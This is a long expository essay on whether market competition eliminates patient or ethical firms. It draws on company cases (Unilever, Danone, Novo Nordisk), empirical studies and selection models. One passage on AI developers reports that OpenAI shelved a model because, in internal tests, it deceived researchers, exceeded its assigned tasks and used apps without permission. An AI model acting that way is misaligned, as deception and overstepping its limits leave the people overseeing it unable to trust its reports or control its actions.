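Unilever's shareholders earned a total return of about 290% during Polman's ten years as chief executive, as his admirers often point out. That period begins near the bottom of the financial crisis, when most shares were cheap, so a fair test would compare Unilever with Nestlé or Procter & Gamble over the same decade. Still, Polman kept his job for ten years despite annoying some investors early on, which is evidence against the idea that the market quickly removes anyone who refuses short-term pressure.

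### The bid from Kraft Heinz

In Stein's model, an honest firm can lose out if a takeover bid arrives while its share price is too low. Unilever faced such a bid in February 2017, when the American food company Kraft Heinz offered about $143 billion for it, roughly 18% above the market price. Kraft Heinz was known for severe cost cutting, the speciality of 3G Capital, the investment firm that helped control it. Unilever refused, and Kraft Heinz withdrew two days after the news broke.

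The bid failed, but it changed Unilever's plans. In April 2017 the company promised to raise its operating margin to 20% by 2020, buy back €5 billion of its shares, increase its dividend by 12% and sell its margarine and spreads business. A year later Unilever announced a further buyback of up to €6 billion, paid for by that sale, and raised the dividend by another 8%.

By Roe's definition, a buyback is short-termist only if the firm had a better use for the money, and Unilever was returning the proceeds of a business it had sold. If its costs had been higher than necessary, the threat of a takeover benefited its owners. Showing that the pressure did harm would require finding worthwhile projects that Unilever dropped to reach its 20% target.

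Kraft Heinz did worse. In February 2019 it cut its dividend and wrote off $15.4 billion, mostly from the value of its brands. Its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day, and it replaced its chief executive a few months later. It had offered to pay for Unilever partly in its own shares, so Unilever investors who accepted and kept them would have shared the loss. The market did punish the company with the more short-term reputation, but only two years after the bid, and by then Kraft Heinz could have owned Unilever.

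### Danone removes its chief executive

Emmanuel Faber became Danone's chief executive in 2014 and later its chairman as well. In June 2020 he persuaded shareholders to make Danone an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status that commits a company to social and environmental goals alongside profit. About 99% voted in favour, according to Econlib's *Danone and the Future of Shareholder Capitalism*. Faber told them they had "toppled the statue of Milton Friedman", the economist who held that a company's duty is to its shareholders. Danone's board dismissed Faber nine months after the vote.

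Two investment funds campaigned publicly for Faber's removal, Bluebell Capital from January 2021 and Artisan Partners from February. Together they owned less than 6% of Danone, according to The Conversation's *Danone's CEO has been ousted for being progressive*. On 1 March the board announced that Faber would step down as chief executive once it had found a successor. Two weeks later it removed him as both chairman and chief executive.

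Most of the evidence suggests that the board was punishing poor results. A case study from the business school INSEAD recounts that Danone's sales, especially of bottled water, suffered badly during the pandemic while other large food companies thrived. The funds complained about weak operations and how Danone had spent its money. People familiar with Danone told ESM Magazine that Faber's changes of strategy had caused disputes inside the company before the funds arrived. Danone also kept its mission status after he left, although FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) expressed doubt that sustainability would remain a priority.

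But patience and performance are hard to separate completely. Bluebell said that Danone had failed to strike the right balance between sustainability and shareholder value, which is partly a criticism of the mission. Some of the poor results were bad luck, because cafés and stations, where people buy a lot of bottled water, were closed in 2020. Like the fund managers' clients during the technology boom, Danone's shareholders couldn't easily tell bad luck from a bad strategy.

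IMD, another business school, argues that a company must underperform to attract a campaign like this, but that underperformance alone is not enough, and that disagreement inside the company gives the funds their leverage. This fits Danone, whose new legal status changed its stated purpose but left shareholders and directors with the same power to remove Faber. Kraft Heinz's chief executive had also lost his job after poor results, though nobody had accused him of focusing too much on the long term.

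### What happens after activists arrive

Bluebell and Artisan were acting as activist investors, who buy a stake in a company and campaign for it to change. If activists usually force companies to sacrifice long-term results, the companies they target should do well at first and badly later.

*The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, examined about 2,000 campaigns by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2007, following each for five years. Share prices rose by about 6% on average around the time a campaign became public, and the gain did not reverse over the following years. Profitability also tended to improve. The paper concluded that the data did not support fears of long-term damage.

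Their critics object to the comparison because activists choose companies that are doing badly, and many such companies recover without help. Suppose a struggling company's return on assets rises from 4% to 6% in the five years after a fund arrives, while similar companies with no activist go from 4% to 7%. The campaign looks like a success only if the other companies are ignored. In *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value*, Martijn Cremers and colleagues matched targets with companies that had been doing equally badly and found that the targets' value improved less.

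Another study, by Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure (2019), found that the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, accounted for the good long-term returns. When the researchers gave larger companies more weight, the returns after a campaign were indistinguishable from zero. Activists therefore do not seem to wreck the typical large company, but they do not clearly improve it either. All these studies also leave out companies that cut investment to avoid becoming a target, and any harm to the public when targets move away from scientific research.

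### Close votes on long-term pay

Comparing patient companies with impatient ones is misleading, because good results make it easier for a company to be patient. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, avoided this problem by studying shareholder votes. Shareholders in US companies sometimes propose tying more of executives' pay to long-term results, for instance by awarding shares that take several years to vest. A company where 50.1% vote in favour should be much like one where 49.9% do, so the result of a very close vote is almost random.

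The sample contains 808 of these votes from 1997 to 2012. On the day of the meeting, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal rose by 1.14% relative to those that narrowly rejected one. That would be worth about $160 million to the median company in the sample. The table shows the estimated effect of passing a proposal on later results, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Year of the vote | Following year | Two to four years after |
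|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Sales growth | −1.5 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Research spending, as a share of assets | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Research spending rose at once, by about a tenth of its average level, and profitability rose about two years later. Profitability fell in the first year, which fits the idea that managers had begun spending on projects that take longer to pay off, but the falls are small enough to be due to chance. The companies later filed more patents. A larger share of these were cited either very often or hardly at all, which suggests that the companies were taking more risks in their research.

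This is better evidence than any company history that firms can benefit from patience, and it suggests that managers, rather than investors, are impatient. Investors rewarded these companies immediately, with the share price rising on the day of the vote. The result also fits the earlier evidence on vesting dates.

The estimates are less secure than readers might expect from the method. Only 65 votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold, so Flammer and Bansal's main figures depend on curves fitted to all 808 votes. Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens (2019) have since warned against using cubic curves like theirs, which can produce misleading jumps at a threshold, although Flammer and Bansal report similar results with simpler curves. Investors may also have welcomed shareholders overruling management, whatever the vote was about. Every company in the study had shareholders active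 enough to put forward a proposal, so the effect may differ at other companies.

Long-term pay also does not help a company that lacks the money to wait. Flammer and Bansal cite research by Souder and Shaver (2010), who found that companies short of cash were less likely to invest in long-term projects. Unilever could raise its advertising spending and its margin in the same quarter, but a company close to break-even would have had to choose between them.

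### Owners who cannot be voted out

Some companies have an owner that never needs to sell. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest firms, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has no shareholders of its own, and its charter often obliges it to keep control of the company. A bidder like Kraft Heinz or a fund like Bluebell therefore cannot win by persuading the other investors.

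In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish firms owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish firms. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had found in 2004 that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as others, so foundation-owned firms do not seem to have survived longer just because nobody could close or sell the bad ones.

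It is harder to know whether foundation ownership is the cause. Founders choose which companies to leave to a foundation, and they may be more likely to choose ones that are already strong. There are no close votes or randomly assigned owners that would let researchers separate the two explanations. Low debt might also explain much of the difference in survival, and a company can keep its debt low under any kind of owner.

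A foundation that controls a company can stop outsiders from forcing a change in leadership, but it can also lose patience and make changes itself. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk. In 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price had fallen by more than half, Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive, and the foundation then replaced much of the board.

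### AI developers ask for common rules

Secure owners and healthy profits protect a company from pressure from investors. They help less when a rival can take the market while the company holds back, a situation AI developers say they fear.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not quite safe enough, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks it was given. OpenAI seems to have made a sacrifice by holding the model back, since it had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

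The visible cost was small, however. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it had new products on sale throughout. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, a delay of two months at most. Holding the model back may even have been more profitable, because few businesses would pay for an agent that uses their software without permission.

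Anthropic's case is harder to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure for the loss there. He also says that Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, some restraint partly makes up for the loss by attracting staff, much as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory allows.

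Restraint does not appear to have ruined Anthropic commercially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the company, describes it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock-market listing on the way. But nobody knows how it would have done with less restraint, or how much restraint it has shown. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei did not delay the listing.

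Both companies say they cannot go much further alone. According to a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July made a similar argument. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require outside audits of every leading developer and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

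David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. Karpf had made much the same charge in September, arguing that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more.

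A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for binding rules, but so would one trying to hold back its competitors, so the request alone cannot settle which view is right. Amodei says openly that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits either motive. The burden each rule would place on the company proposing it is a more useful guide. Audits that Anthropic already undergoes are the easiest to explain as self-interest. The waiting period is harder to explain that way, because the leading company would usually have to stop first while the others caught up. But each rival would then have to wait too, which could leave the companies in much the same order.

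Karpf's more practical objection is about the evaluators Anthropic has invited to work inside the company. He points out that governments require banks to have supervisors on their premises, and he asks who will pay the evaluators of AI companies and how they will stay independent when the companies can offer them much better-paid jobs. The Gujarat experiment, which changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, gives some reason to take this objection seriously. A law could impose similar conditions on AI developers, but a company that invites its own evaluators can change the terms.

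No such law existed at the start of December 2026. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the companies' September appeals were meeting political resistance in Washington. Until Congress acts, each developer has to decide alone how long to hold back a model, and OpenAI's delay was too short to show how much a long one would harm the developer.

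## Economic models of which firms survive

Company histories cover a handful of firms over a few years, and nobody knows how those firms would have fared if they had chosen differently. Economists have therefore also used mathematical models to study the claim that competition drives out patient firms. These models can follow many firms until it is clear which ones survive. In most of them, patient firms tend to do better. In some, a firm can also gain an advantage by harming its rivals, even at a cost to itself.

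### The original argument

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman defended economists' assumption that firms maximise profit, which looked unrealistic because few managers make the necessary calculations. Alchian wrote in 1950 that the calculations don't matter, because "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear". Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a firm that happens to behave as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and gain the resources to grow. Any other firm, he said, will lose resources and can survive only if outsiders keep supplying more.

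This process should work against short-sighted firms, which forgo profit, rather than patient ones. It is much harder on a firm like the shoe factory in Shleifer's example, which permanently gives up profit if it refuses to hire children.

Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists who justify profit maximisation by natural selection should model the selection itself instead of assuming its result. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) does this for an industry where one new firm enters every period, picks its output at random and never changes it. A firm leaves once its total losses exceed its total profits. When each firm is tiny compared with the market and entry is cheap, new firms keep arriving until prices are so low that almost no firm can survive. The firms that remain have the best technology, the most favourable demand and, by luck, the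 output that maximises their profit.

No surviving firm in Luo's model has profit to spare for ethical conduct. In Alchian's account, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones, so a firm with a comfortable margin could give up some of it and still survive. We can also learn little about patience from Luo's model, because each firm chooses one output for life and makes no investments that take time to pay off.

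### Patient owners outgrow impatient ones

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models an economy in which firms cannot borrow or sell shares. Each firm has one owner, who every period sells its output, spends part of the revenue on personal consumption and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. Some firms maximise profit, while others follow less profitable rules.

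Their main theorem identifies the owners who last. Let β be an owner's discount factor, and let R be the firm's marginal return, which is the revenue that the last unit of money put into the firm brings in a period later. To compare owner k with owner h, calculate this ratio for every period and multiply the results together:

(βₖ × Rₖ) / (βₕ × Rₕ)

If the product shrinks towards zero over time, so does owner k's share of the economy's capital. Patience and profitability count equally, so an owner can make up for a lack of one with more of the other.

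The calculation is simplest for owners who value every doubling of their spending equally, because they reinvest a share of revenue equal to their discount factor. Suppose a patient owner has a discount factor of 0.96 and an impatient one 0.90. If both firms earn the same return, the impatient owner's wealth falls by 6.25% a period relative to the patient owner's (0.90 / 0.96 = 0.9375). After 50 periods, the ratio of their wealth is about 4% of its starting value.

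To keep up, the impatient owner needs a gross return about 6.7% higher (0.96 / 0.90) in every period. If the patient owner's firm turns 100 into 110, the impatient owner's has to turn 100 into more than 117.

| Impatient owner's gross return, compared with the patient owner's | Relative wealth after 10 periods (1 at the start) | Relative wealth after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.52 | 0.04 |
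| 3% higher | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 6.7% higher | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% higher | 1.36 | 4.66 |

A badly run firm can even outgrow a well-run one if its owner is more patient. Suppose the impatient owner's firm maximises profit and turns 100 into 120, while the patient owner's firm wastes money and turns 100 into 114. The impatient owner reinvests 90% of the total, or 108, and the patient owner reinvests 96%, or 109.44, so the wasteful firm slowly takes over. Friedman's claim that markets select for profit maximisers therefore holds in this model only among owners who are about equally patient.

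All this concerns how much owners save, not which projects managers choose. An impatient owner who spends early and lets the firm shrink is not making a mistake, because that plan suits the owner best. A short-sighted manager instead affects the outcome by lowering the firm's return. Suppose two firms start at the same size and have equally patient owners, but one earns 9% a year and the other, whose manager turns down good projects, earns 8%. The second firm shrinks relative to the first, as Friedman expected, but after 50 years it is still 63% as large. Several chief executives in a row could make the same mistake and retire before it did the firm much visible harm.

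The model also leaves out the danger that closed the careful fund in Shleifer and Vishny's example, because it assumes that every investment pays off exactly one period later and that everyone forecasts prices correctly. It cannot represent a project that loses money for three years before it earns any.

### When selection keeps the wrong firms

Selection can fail even in this simple economy, because a firm's growth changes the prices it faces. The only maker of a product can't disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because the product's price would rise without limit as the firm shrank.

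In another of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms make two goods from the same input, and buyers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions. Two firms specialise, each making mostly one good. The other two make a more even mix but are less efficient, since the specialists together could produce more of both goods from the same input. When a specialist grows, its good becomes too plentiful and the price collapses, so the specialists swing between profit and loss. These swings slow the long-run growth of a firm that expands by reinvesting. A firm that gains 50% in one period and loses 40% in the next ends up 10% smaller, even though its average return is positive.

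If buyers care enough about the proportions of the two goods, only the two inefficient firms survive. A newcomer with one of the efficient technologies loses its money even if it starts with a third of all the capital. The efficient firms would win if they merged, because a single owner could then balance the two goods. The inefficient firms benefit from steadier income. Their owners are no more patient than the others, since all the owners in this example have the same discount factor.

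Investors might correct such failures by moving money to the best firms. If they all forecast perfectly, they do so at once and no inefficient firm ever operates. But then there are no inefficient firms for competition to eliminate, and the theory assumes the foresight it was supposed to explain. If investors disagree, selection acts on the investors, and each firm's success depends on how well the investors who believe in it do.

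Blume and Easley give an example with two investors. The first always puts an eighth of their wealth into a technology that produces 20% less than an available alternative. The second is better informed and never uses the bad technology, but expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational and does not adjust when actual prices differ. The second investor takes over only if they start with more than 99.94% of all the wealth. Otherwise the first keeps between roughly 29% and 62% of it indefinitely, and the bad technology stays in use.

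Investors who correctly predicted everything, including other people's mistakes, would do better, but Blume and Easley find it unreasonable to assume that a market contains such people. A later review, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010), concludes that markets reliably favour people with correct beliefs only under fairly strict conditions. For example, people must be equally patient and able to trade against every risk. Outside money can therefore keep a patient company alive through years of losses, as it did Amazon, but it can also sustain a company that wastes it.

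### Firms that keep more cash than their owners want

The firms in Blume and Easley's model face no bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999) added bad luck in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and reached a conclusion that sounds like the reverse of Friedman's. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random around an average. Each firm adds its earnings to a cash reserve and decides how much to pay out. If the reserve falls to zero, the firm closes for good.

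Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of the money a firm pays out. To maximise it, a firm should pay out nothing while its reserve is below a certain limit and everything above that limit. Extra cash lowers the risk of failure, but by less as the reserve grows, and beyond the limit it is worth more to the owners if the firm pays it out. Because the reserve can never grow past the limit, a run of losses long enough to use it up will eventually occur. A profit-maximising firm is therefore certain to fail, however much money it starts with.

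A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average can let its reserve grow without limit, and it may last for ever. Let m be its average yearly earnings, s their variance, w its steady yearly payout and y its starting reserve. As long as w is below m, the chance that the firm never fails is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y / s).

Suppose a firm starts with 50 in cash and earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If its owners discount at 8%, the limit that maximises profit is about 65.

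| What the firm pays out | Chance of lasting for ever | Present value of its payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above a reserve of 65 | 0% | 109 |
| 8 a year | 39% | 72 |
| 5 a year | 71% | 52 |
| 2 a year | 86% | 23 |

The firm that is certain to fail is worth the most to its owners. Its policy takes full account of the distant future, so it is not short-sighted, and with these numbers it lasts about 43 years on average. The most durable firm keeps so much cash that its payouts are worth less than half of the 50 its owners put in. A company's long life is therefore poor evidence that its policies served its owners well.

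A firm that hoards cash still has to attract investors. A payout of 5 a year is worth slightly more than the 50 invested, so investors with no better use for their money would accept it. Dutta and Radner also describe an entrepreneur who pays investors the going return and builds the reserve from profit he or she could have taken out. This works only if the firm can earn more than investors demand. If anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit, investors would demand all of a firm's profit, and only profit maximisers would attract funding. Dutta and Radner think it obvious that real firms can't be copied so easily. Even a short delay in copying leaves some room for firms that don't maximise profit.

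They then let new firms of both kinds enter in every period. The number of profit maximisers levels off because each one eventually fails, while firms that never fail accumulate, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers. This could take centuries. If ten profit maximisers with the numbers in the example started every year alongside one firm that never fails, the maximisers would level off at about 430, and the other firms would take more than four centuries to outnumber them.

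Several things could weaken the result. A profit-maximising firm that runs out of cash might raise more, though Dutta and Radner argue that its owners will eventually give up if raising money becomes more expensive each time. A firm with a lot of cash may attract a takeover bid, and they accept that this threat could limit how much a firm hoards. Unilever, for example, returned money to shareholders after the Kraft Heinz bid. Dutta and Radner had only preliminary findings on rivalry between firms that sell to the same customers, which suggested that such rivalry guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximisers.

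The mechanism is believable, and it would help explain why Danish companies owned by foundations borrow little and outlast others. A firm also needs a reserve to delay a product or keep its laboratory open during a slump. In this model, firms with enough money in reserve to wait are more likely to survive, and the main threat to them is owners who want the money now.

### Profiting from a rival's larger loss

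In a market with a few large sellers, unlike in Dutta and Radner's model, one firm's conduct affects the others' earnings. A firm with market power can then raise its chances of outliving its competitors by acting in ways that lower its own profit but lower theirs by more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. But if firm A produces 5, the price falls to 3, A's profit falls by 1 to 15, and B's falls by 4 to 12. If the market rewards whichever firm earns more, A's choice now looks like the better one. When B copies it, the price falls to 2 and each earns 10.

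| Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firms would do best by producing 3 each, but A gains by expanding first, so ordinary self-interest leads both to produce 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms compete for relative profit instead, they keep expanding until the price falls to zero. The difference between their profits is the price multiplied by the difference in their outputs, so the larger producer earns more than its rival as long as the price is above cost, even if expanding has reduced its own profit.

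Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, showed that the same thing happens without any firm closing. The firms in the model tend to copy whatever has been most successful and occasionally try something else at random. In the long run they all produce as if they had no influence on the price, which in the example means 6 each. This does not require spite, because a manager who copies a more profitable competitor does not notice that the competitor's expansion has lowered every firm's profit.

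Selection in these models therefore destroys cooperation without favouring impatience. Firm A does not later lose what it gains early, and a firm that sticks to 4 units falls behind in every period when its rival produces 5. Customers benefit because they get 12 units instead of 8 and pay almost nothing for them. If making the product polluted a river, people downstream would face 50% more pollution.

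This describes real firms only if relative profit decides who survives. B still earns 12 when A expands, and a firm with a healthy profit doesn't need to beat its competitor. Relative results do matter for fund managers such as Tony Dye, because clients compare them in league tables. Relative profit also matters if both firms are close to breaking even. If each has fixed costs of 13 a year, they make 3 each when both produce 4, but when A raises its output to 5, A makes 2 and B loses 1. B can't avoid a loss by changing its output, because its best reply is to produce 3.5, which earns only 12.25 before fixed costs.

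If B then closes, A can produce 6 units, sell them at 6 each and take in 36 a year instead of 16. A far-sighted firm would give up 1 a year for several years to gain 20 a year afterwards, provided no new competitor arrived. As with the lenient garage, valuing the future more makes the harmful choice more attractive.

In theory, Vega Redondo's result breaks down if firms' costs differ even slightly, as Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues found in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (2010). Suppose B pays 1 for each unit while A still pays nothing, and both produce 5. If A cuts back to 4, the price rises to 3, and A earns 12 while B earns 10. B then copies the cut, so output falls instead of rising. With such cost differences, the firms can spend time at any output level, as long as they all produce the same amount. But when Apesteguia and colleagues ran laboratory markets, the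 outcome was close to the fully competitive one, so their theory predicted it less well than the simpler theory they had corrected.

Longer experiments ended differently. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues had people run firms in groups of two or three without telling them how profits depended on output. Participants saw only what each firm had produced and earned. Within 50 periods they had driven the price down almost to cost, as the imitation theory predicts. Most earlier experiments had stopped at about that point, but these ran for 1,200 periods. After about 100 periods, participants began to cut their output, and they kept cutting it until it was below the level that corresponds to 4 each in the example.

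People who started by copying the winner eventually reached something like cooperation, though they had no way to make an agreement. This fits the 1 − 1/N condition, under which cooperation is easiest to sustain with two or three firms. But a real company near break-even might not survive hundreds of periods of selling at cost.

### Which producers close in practice

These models give different results partly because they are based on different assumptions about what makes a firm close. Data on real closures can rule out some of these assumptions, but most studies measure a firm's productivity by its revenue, which depends on both how much it produces and the price it charges. Suppose two plants use the same labour and materials. One makes 110 tonnes and sells them at 9 a tonne, for 990, while the other makes 100 tonnes and sells them at 10, for 1,000. By revenue the second plant looks more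 productive, although the first makes more from the same inputs.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from demand by studying industries with data on each producer's prices and quantities. More efficient producers tended to charge less, so their revenue understated their advantage. Once separated, efficiency and demand both had larger effects on survival than earlier work had suggested.

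Real markets therefore select for profitability, as Friedman said, but efficiency is only one way to be profitable. A producer's survival also depends on whether customers like what it sells, so a strict garage can be efficient and still lose its customers.

Selection is also much weaker in practice than in Luo's model. *Firm Dynamics and Productivity*, a later review by John Haltiwanger, reports that productivity varies widely among firms even within narrowly defined industries, though the more productive firms are more likely to survive and grow. Such wide differences could not last if markets quickly removed every firm that fell short of the best. Many firms can evidently earn less than they might and still survive. The data record what a plant makes and sells, not how far ahead its managers look, so they don't show how many firms use this leeway for patience or ethical conduct.

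Foster and her co-authors found that young plants were about as efficient as established ones but had far fewer customers than established plants charging the same prices. Later work by the same team found that this gap closes very slowly. A new plant can therefore run out of money before enough customers come, even if nothing else is wrong with it. An established company that opens the same plant can use its other earnings to keep it running until they do.

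## Simulations of firms judged before their long-term work pays off

Organisational theorists argue that competition might remove firms with good prospects even if no manager is short-sighted. Customers and investors decide a firm's fate from its results so far, but those results can be a poor guide to a firm that is still searching for something better. For example, a new plant with few customers can look like a failure when it is only unfinished. This argument is a version of the selection claim, and much of the support for it comes from computer simulations.

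### Exploring and exploiting

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March divided what firms do into exploration (trying things whose value nobody yet knows) and exploitation (getting better at what they already do). Basic research is mostly exploration, while cutting the cost of an existing product is exploitation. A firm has to divide its money and attention between the two. If it only explores, it pays for experiments without profiting much from them, and if it only exploits, it gets stuck with a second-best product or method.

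Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, and managers can easily see which of their actions worked. Practice then makes the firm better at the familiar activity, so it gains even more by continuing. A firm can become so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when the firm first tries it.

But March also showed that competition can favour exploration. In his second model, each firm's result is a random draw from a bell curve. If a typical firm averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an exploring firm averages 98 with a standard deviation of 15, the exploring firm beats a single typical rival 46% of the time. Against 100 typical rivals, it comes first about 4% of the time, compared with 1% for a typical firm, and last about 7% of the time. Competition therefore encourages exploration when the leader gets most of the rewards, but discourages it when the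 firms at the bottom are closed.

### What experience teaches managers

Levinthal and March argued in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993) that learning from experience leads firms to neglect the distant future, the wider system they belong to and the risk of failure. One of their examples is Ford, which became so specialised in making the Model T cheaply that it had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

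Managers in this account rely too much on what they already do well because it has worked before, so a monopolist could make the same mistake. Levinthal and March even thought market power could make the problem worse, since a firm that can impose its products on customers gets little practice in adapting. Their argument gives a reason to expect firms to be short-sighted without showing that competition is the cause.

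Part of the problem comes from each firm acting in its own interest. A firm bears the losses from its own failed experiments, while its rivals can copy the successful ones. Each firm may therefore do best by letting others experiment, but if they all do this, there is nothing new to copy.

Firms can also explore too much. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to disappoint until a firm has learned to use them. A struggling firm can go from one new idea to the next without giving any of them time to work.

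Levinthal and March also drew on research showing that people generally take more risks as they fall further below their target, but become very cautious when their survival is in doubt. Pressure could therefore lead a firm that is missing its targets to explore more, and one close to bankruptcy to stop exploring. That would fit what happened as Chinese imports grew, when patenting fell most at American manufacturers with little capital.

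### Two firms whose results cross

Suppose a steady firm refines its existing product while a searching firm develops a new one. After round 8, the steady firm's results stay at 57 and the searching firm's stay at 70.

| Round | Steady firm's result | Searching firm's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 44 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 |
| 4 | 56 | 45 |
| 5 | 57 | 52 |
| 6 | 57 | 60 |
| 7 | 57 | 66 |
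| 8 | 57 | 70 |

The steady firm survives if the market closes the weaker firm in rounds 2 to 5, but the searching firm survives if the closure comes in round 6 or later. An investor who averages all the results so far would not prefer the searching firm until round 10. If each round is a year and the owners discount at 8%, the searching firm is worth about 77 more than the steady firm at the start, so closing it early destroys value.

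Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, used a less abrupt rule in their simulation. A firm's chance of surviving each period is

(its own result / the best firm's result)^Z,

where a higher Z means stricter selection. With Z at 1, the searching firm has a 73% chance of surviving round 3 (40 / 55), and a 44% chance of getting through all four rounds in which it is behind. With Z at 2, the second figure falls to 20%.

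### How the simulated firms search

Each firm in Levinthal and Posen's simulation makes 20 yes-or-no choices, in two groups of ten that might represent research and marketing. The payoff from each choice depends on five others in its own group and about two in the other group, just as the best weight for a laptop depends on its screen size and on whether the company sells to consumers or businesses. For each choice, the computer assigns a random payoff between 0 and 1 to every combination of that choice and the others it depends on. A firm's performance is the average of its 20 payoffs.

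A firm has about a million possible strategies and explores them by changing one choice at a time. It stops when no single change would help, even though changing several choices together might. Researchers picture this as a landscape with many hills, where a firm that only walks uphill ends on a nearby summit that may not be the highest.

Levinthal and Posen compared four ways of searching:

- A blind firm makes a change to find out what it does, then reverses it in the next period if performance has fallen.
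- An integrated firm tests each change beforehand and makes it only if the whole firm would gain.
- A parallel firm has separate research and marketing departments, each of which tests changes but considers only its own results.
- A sequential firm works like the parallel one, except that it puts all its effort into research until period 30. Technology start-ups often do something similar, leaving marketing until they have a working prototype.

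Without selection, all four kinds end up with the same average performance, 0.69. The blind and sequential firms take longer to reach it.

Levinthal and Posen then added selection to simulated groups of 200 firms over 100 periods. Weak selection removed about half the firms and strong selection about 95%. They also calculated how each removed firm would have performed had it survived, which nobody can do for real companies.

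### Which firms the market removes too early

Under strong selection, about ten of the 200 firms survive. The table shows the percentage of survivors that were not among the best N firms at the end, where N is the number of survivors.

| Way of searching | Survivors that were the wrong firms |
|---|---|
| Integrated | 65% |
| Parallel | 66% |
| Blind | 71% |
| Sequential | 77% |

These error rates are high, but random selection would have picked the wrong firms about 95% of the time. Weak selection produced fewer errors, about 40% for blind firms, and Levinthal and Posen suggest that gentler selection may be better for society if closing a firm destroys what it knows. But picking the better half of a group is much easier than picking the best twentieth. Chance alone would give an error rate of about 49% under weak selection, so strong selection improved on chance by far more.

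The errors also did fairly little harm to performance. The reported differences imply that strong selection raised the average final performance of blind firms by roughly 0.05. The gain was about 9% larger for integrated firms and 7% smaller for sequential ones. Many of the wrong survivors must have been nearly as good as the firms they displaced.

Selection works best when early results predict later ones. The correlation between performance in period 15 and in period 100 was 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for blind firms and 0.27 for sequential firms. (For integrated firms, early results explain about 27% of the differences in final performance, which is the square of 0.52, but the paper mistakenly treats the correlation itself as the share explained.) An integrated firm never makes a change that lowers its performance, so it will always do at least as well as its latest result. A sequential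 firm's early results are much less informative, because once it starts work on marketing, much of what it learned about research no longer applies.

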